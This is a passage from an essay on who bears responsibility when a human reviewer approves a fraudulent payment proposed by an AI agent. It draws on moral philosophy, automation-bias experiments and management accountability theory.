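The provider often knows about a flaw, or could, because it sees failures across many customers, while each customer sees only its own. If its software accepted a reply to the forged email as confirmation and then labelled the change "low risk", the provider helped cause both the error and the supervisor's failure to catch it. The provider can protect every customer by correcting the flaw once, whereas asking thousands of supervisors to compensate for it would take much more work.

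The agent's provider doesn't know how many payments each customer has one person review, and a customer may have turned off the safeguards. The provider should therefore be held responsible for how the agent behaves and what the approval screen makes possible, and less responsible for how a customer staffs the review.

#### Nobody, with compensation

Sometimes everyone takes reasonable care and harm happens anyway. People looking for someone to blame will then usually settle on whoever was nearest. It may be better to admit that nobody was at fault and compensate the victim. New Zealand has done this for accidental injuries since 1974. People there claim from a public scheme without proving fault and, in return, mostly can't sue for compensation. The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argues that a responsibility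 gap can be welcome when a machine takes over a choice in which every option is morally bad, because it spares a person the burden.

This is a humane position, but companies would be tempted to overuse it. Victims often want an explanation as well as money, and a company that can always settle by paying has less reason to find out what went wrong. The position doesn't fit the $48,000 payment well, because a phone call would probably have prevented it. It fits better if the supervisor does phone, but the supplier's own bookkeeper is part of the fraud.

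These positions are more compatible than they seem. Compensation is a fixed sum, so one party's share reduces another's, but the supervisor, the finance director and the provider can each owe an explanation without reducing what the others owe. The finance director's explanation matters most for this payment, because the director had the most power to change the arrangement.

### Tracking and tracing

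*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for judging the whole supervision arrangement instead of the individual supervisor. The paper grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The test is whether its behaviour would change if the reason were different. The payments company wants to pay its suppliers and nobody else. The agent would have proposed the payment if the new account had belonged to the supplier, and it proposed the same payment even though the account belonged to a thief. So on this point the agent didn't track the company's reason.

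Adding the supervisor doesn't help, because her screen would have looked the same in both cases, and she and the agent would still have sent the money. If her screen had shown the old account and the sender's history, her decision could have depended on the facts, and her approval would have added some control.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons by how close they are to the action. Baum and colleagues repeat their example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, an agent handling payments can match every amount to its invoice and still fail to protect the company from fraud, and a supervisor who checks only the amounts will miss that failure.

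Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The supervisor doesn't meet this condition if nobody has told her that emails can mislead the agent. The IT manager or an engineer at the provider might meet it. A company can't meet it just by appointing someone, because that person must also understand the system.

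The conditions explain well why an approval button may add no control, but they don't determine which of several qualified people should be held responsible, or for what. They also haven't ended the philosophical argument. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), there is little consensus on solutions based on human control or on those based on people's ability to answer for outcomes.

### Answering without being at fault

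Baum and colleagues combine the two approaches. They argue that the person who sets an agent's rules and inspects its work owes an explanation when the agent causes harm, even if that person did nothing wrong. They call this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from offences that a court can punish without proof of intent or carelessness. Owing an explanation does not imply blame, which follows only if the person can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

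The idea comes from Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper and developed the idea in reply to the philosopher David Shoemaker. Shoemaker holds that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, which they lack when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kiener accepts the requirement but distinguishes the opportunity to notice a danger at the time from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. Suppose the head of a research group tells an agent to keep drafts confidential and checks its work regularly, but the agent leaks one in a way nobody could have predicted. Although she had no chance to stop that leak, she had an earlier chance to guard against leaks, so the colleague whose draft was leaked can ask what precautions she took.

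This seems right for someone who chose to use an agent and decided how it would work. The colleague deserves more than "nobody could have known", and a good explanation takes the group leader little effort.

The payments supervisor is in a different position, because other people set the agent's rules. Baum and colleagues' account doesn't cover such shared oversight, but their reasoning suggests how to extend it. If people have a duty to explain because they could have taken precautions earlier, those who could do less should have less to explain. The finance director could have required telephone calls, hired colleagues or refused to deploy the agent, and owes a full account of the arrangement. The supervisor could do little more than use her 42 seconds sensibly and warn somebody, so she owes an account only of those two things.

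Even if a supervisor lacked the resources to prevent an error, it is fair to ask her what she saw. The question may help her, since it lets her say that she couldn't open the email. Asking her to justify the loss is unfair because she would have to defend other people's decisions. Demanding an explanation is also unfair when she has no access to the evidence. Under Baum and colleagues' scheme, someone who can't justify or excuse a failure remains open to blame, and she may be unable to prove a good excuse if the company kept no record of her screen or workload.

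It also matters who else is questioned about the error. If the supervisor has to attend three meetings about the payment and the finance director attends none, everybody in the office will conclude that the company blames the supervisor, whatever it calls the meetings. Baum and colleagues themselves warn that a deployment that demands constant attention from an unsupported person will fail in practice, and say that organisations must treat the time this attention takes as non-negotiable.

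### Whether accountability makes people check more

*Accountability and Automation Bias* by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) reports the best-known experiment on whether accountability works. In a simplified flight simulator, students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but occasionally missed an event or recommended something the gauges contradicted.

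The researchers told some students that they would have to explain different aspects of their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer events and followed fewer wrong recommendations than those who didn't expect to answer for anything. Students who expected to answer for their speed or steering showed no such improvement. If the payments supervisor's manager asks her only about the length of the queue, she is accountable for speed, and this evidence suggests that won't make her a better reviewer.

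The students had plenty of room to improve. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on related experiments, Skitka describes 80 students who used a similar simulator. Those with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 0.2. The aided students also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong recommendations, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right. Extra effort helps a great deal when, as here, the correct answer is on the screen and takes a glance to find.

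The effect on professionals is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots know they answer for the safety of the flight, so being interviewed by an experimenter may have added little. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

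Two later student experiments suggest that accountability helps. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but accountability eliminated the difference. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether the effect requires an experimenter in the room. Of 40 people who played a game with an automated partner, half expected an interview and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but not measurably in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability with automation, and notes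 that nobody knew how long the effect lasts. It might fade as interviews become routine, since a supervisor may hardly think about them by her third month.

### Experiments with AI advice

Some of the automation bias that researchers find may come from participants who have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work they knew. The survey suggests that missing incentives explain much of the difference. That would support holding supervisors responsible, but the experts also knew more, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge.

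Experiments that change only the responsibility are less encouraging. In *Check the box!*, participants chose between job candidates with advice from an AI system. In the first task, participants reminded of their responsibility spent 55 seconds on the detailed information about candidates, those who learned that the system made errors spent 74 seconds, and the control group spent 48. Each group had only about 30 people and the times within it varied a lot, so the difference between 55 and 48 seconds could be due to chance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* also reports that stressing people's responsibility for a hiring decision didn't help.

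Financial incentives can worsen people's judgments when they work with AI. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid about 300 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Correct answers earned a 50-cent bonus, and in one condition each wrong answer cost 80 cents. Workers facing this penalty were somewhat less likely to stick to a correct answer when the AI contradicted them, though the difference could be due to chance. In another condition, workers earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds, and their accuracy fell. They took 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than the limit required.

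The hotel task helps explain why the penalty failed. People working alone judge about 55% of these reviews correctly, barely better than guessing. The students in the flight simulator could check a gauge for the right answer, but a worker may learn nothing new by rereading a fake review.

How and when people learn that they are responsible may matter more than how much responsibility they have. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own if the two differed.

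| What the physicians were told about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (control) | 59% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 60% |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 50% |
| Reminders of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 72% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference, which weakens the case that naming a responsible person improves reviews. Timely reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 21), but the size of that gain is uncertain because each group had only 24 physicians. The drop under equal responsibility could be due to chance, but those physicians' confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well than in the control group.

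The reminders may not suit a supervisor, because they appear when a reviewer disagrees with the AI. The reviewer has to form an opinion first, but a supervisor sees the agent's proposal before she has one. No reminder appears if the physician and the AI make the same mistake, as happens when a supervisor misses an agent's error. Physicians who got reminders also changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so some of the gain could come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice.

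### What pressure can't do

Suppose the threat of discipline makes the supervisor work twice as effectively, so that she learns as much in 42 seconds as she used to in 84. Suppose also that four of the day's 12 wrong payments are frauds that only the emails would reveal. On the illustrative detection curve, the number she catches of the other eight rises from 2.4 to four. This is a real gain, but it takes an implausibly large effort. She still catches none of the four frauds, however severe the threat.

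Pressure can also change which way she guesses. If a payment has probability p of being wrong, and she would suffer M for approving a wrong one and R for rejecting a correct one, rejecting is safer for her when

p × M > (1 − p) × R

About 2% of the payments are wrong. If she can't learn anything useful about a payment in 42 seconds, her best choice is to approve everything when M is less than 49 times R and reject everything when it is more. She has no reason to look more closely in either case. A company that keeps raising the penalty for missed errors might see no change for a long time, then find hundreds of honest suppliers unpaid.

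A real supervisor would learn something from the screen and respond more gradually, perhaps by rejecting every payment with a new account number. Rewards can also have unwanted effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that fixed incentives led people to game the system for the reward, while incentives that adapted to the situation reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved results.

Punishing supervisors can also discourage them from reporting errors they discover later. If a supervisor realises at 16:00 that she approved a fraudulent payment at 14:48, the bank may still be able to recall the money, but she has a reason to say nothing if she expects to be dismissed. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, expected to find fewer medication errors in better-led hospital nursing teams. She found more recorded errors, apparently because nurses in those teams were less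 afraid to report them. If a company punishes its supervisors and then sees fewer errors, it can't tell from the count alone whether they are making fewer or hiding more.

Organizations can avoid some of this by changing how they hold supervisors accountable. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking most when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they decided rather than how things turned out. Wilkins notes that people at work usually do know what their audience wants to hear. The supervisor's manager, for example, wants the queue cleared. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites research in which anticipating a third party's preferences sometimes led to worse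 decisions. So it would probably be better for the supervisor to explain a few randomly chosen approvals each week to an auditor who cares whether she made the checks than to explain every loss to her manager.

### Whether responsibility should match authority

Henri Fayol, who ran a French mining company, included the idea that responsibility and authority belong together among his principles of management in 1916. He mainly wanted people with power to answer for using it, and observed that people seek authority as much as they fear responsibility. Later managers also applied the rule in reverse, so that nobody should answer for a result they had no power to affect. In accounting this became the controllability principle, under which a company judges managers only on the costs and revenues they control. A shop manager might answer for overtime but not for the rent that head office negotiated.

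Taken literally, the controllability principle excuses almost everyone, because hardly anybody controls a result completely. In *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988), the accounting scholars Rick Antle and Joel Demski argued instead that a measure belongs in someone's evaluation if it provides information about what that person did, even if the person can't control it. The agent's error rate passes this test. The supervisor can't change it, but nobody can interpret the number of errors she missed without knowing how many the agent made.

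Robert Simons of Harvard Business School objects to the principle itself. In *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), he argues that companies should often hold managers accountable for more than they control. A manager who is accountable for customer satisfaction but doesn't run the delivery department has to persuade colleagues, borrow resources and find new ways of working. If her responsibilities ended where her authority did, she could ignore problems that fell between departments. Simons later called the difference between what managers are accountable for and what they control the "entrepreneurial gap".

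Missed errors are often ones that no department was responsible for catching. The forged email passed through the IT manager's software and the supervisor's queue, but neither the manager nor the supervisor was responsible for checking who owned the account. If one person had been accountable for the whole result, that person might have noticed the problem.

But Simons's managers have months to improve a result and can decide how to do it, while the supervisor has 42 seconds and two buttons. She can innovate only in how she gets through the queue, and the ways to save time there are mostly shortcuts. Simons also recommends the gap only when a job's resources balance its demands. Those resources include the budget and staff a person controls and the help they can expect from colleagues. A job with wide accountability, little control and no help meets neither his standard nor Fayol's.

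His reasons apply much better to the finance director. The director doesn't control the agent's model or the fraudster, but can bargain with the provider, hire people, change permissions and require the IT manager and the supervisor to meet. Holding the director accountable for all losses from wrong payments, including those that nobody in the company directly caused, gives someone with the power to act a reason to look for the gaps.

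They could carry over to the supervisor in a limited way if the company changed her job. It might give her two hours a week away from the queue, access to past errors and the right to a reply from the IT manager, then ask her to help reduce the number of frauds that reach her screen. She still wouldn't control that number, but she would have some influence over it, and she probably knows more than anyone else in the company about what is missing from the screen.
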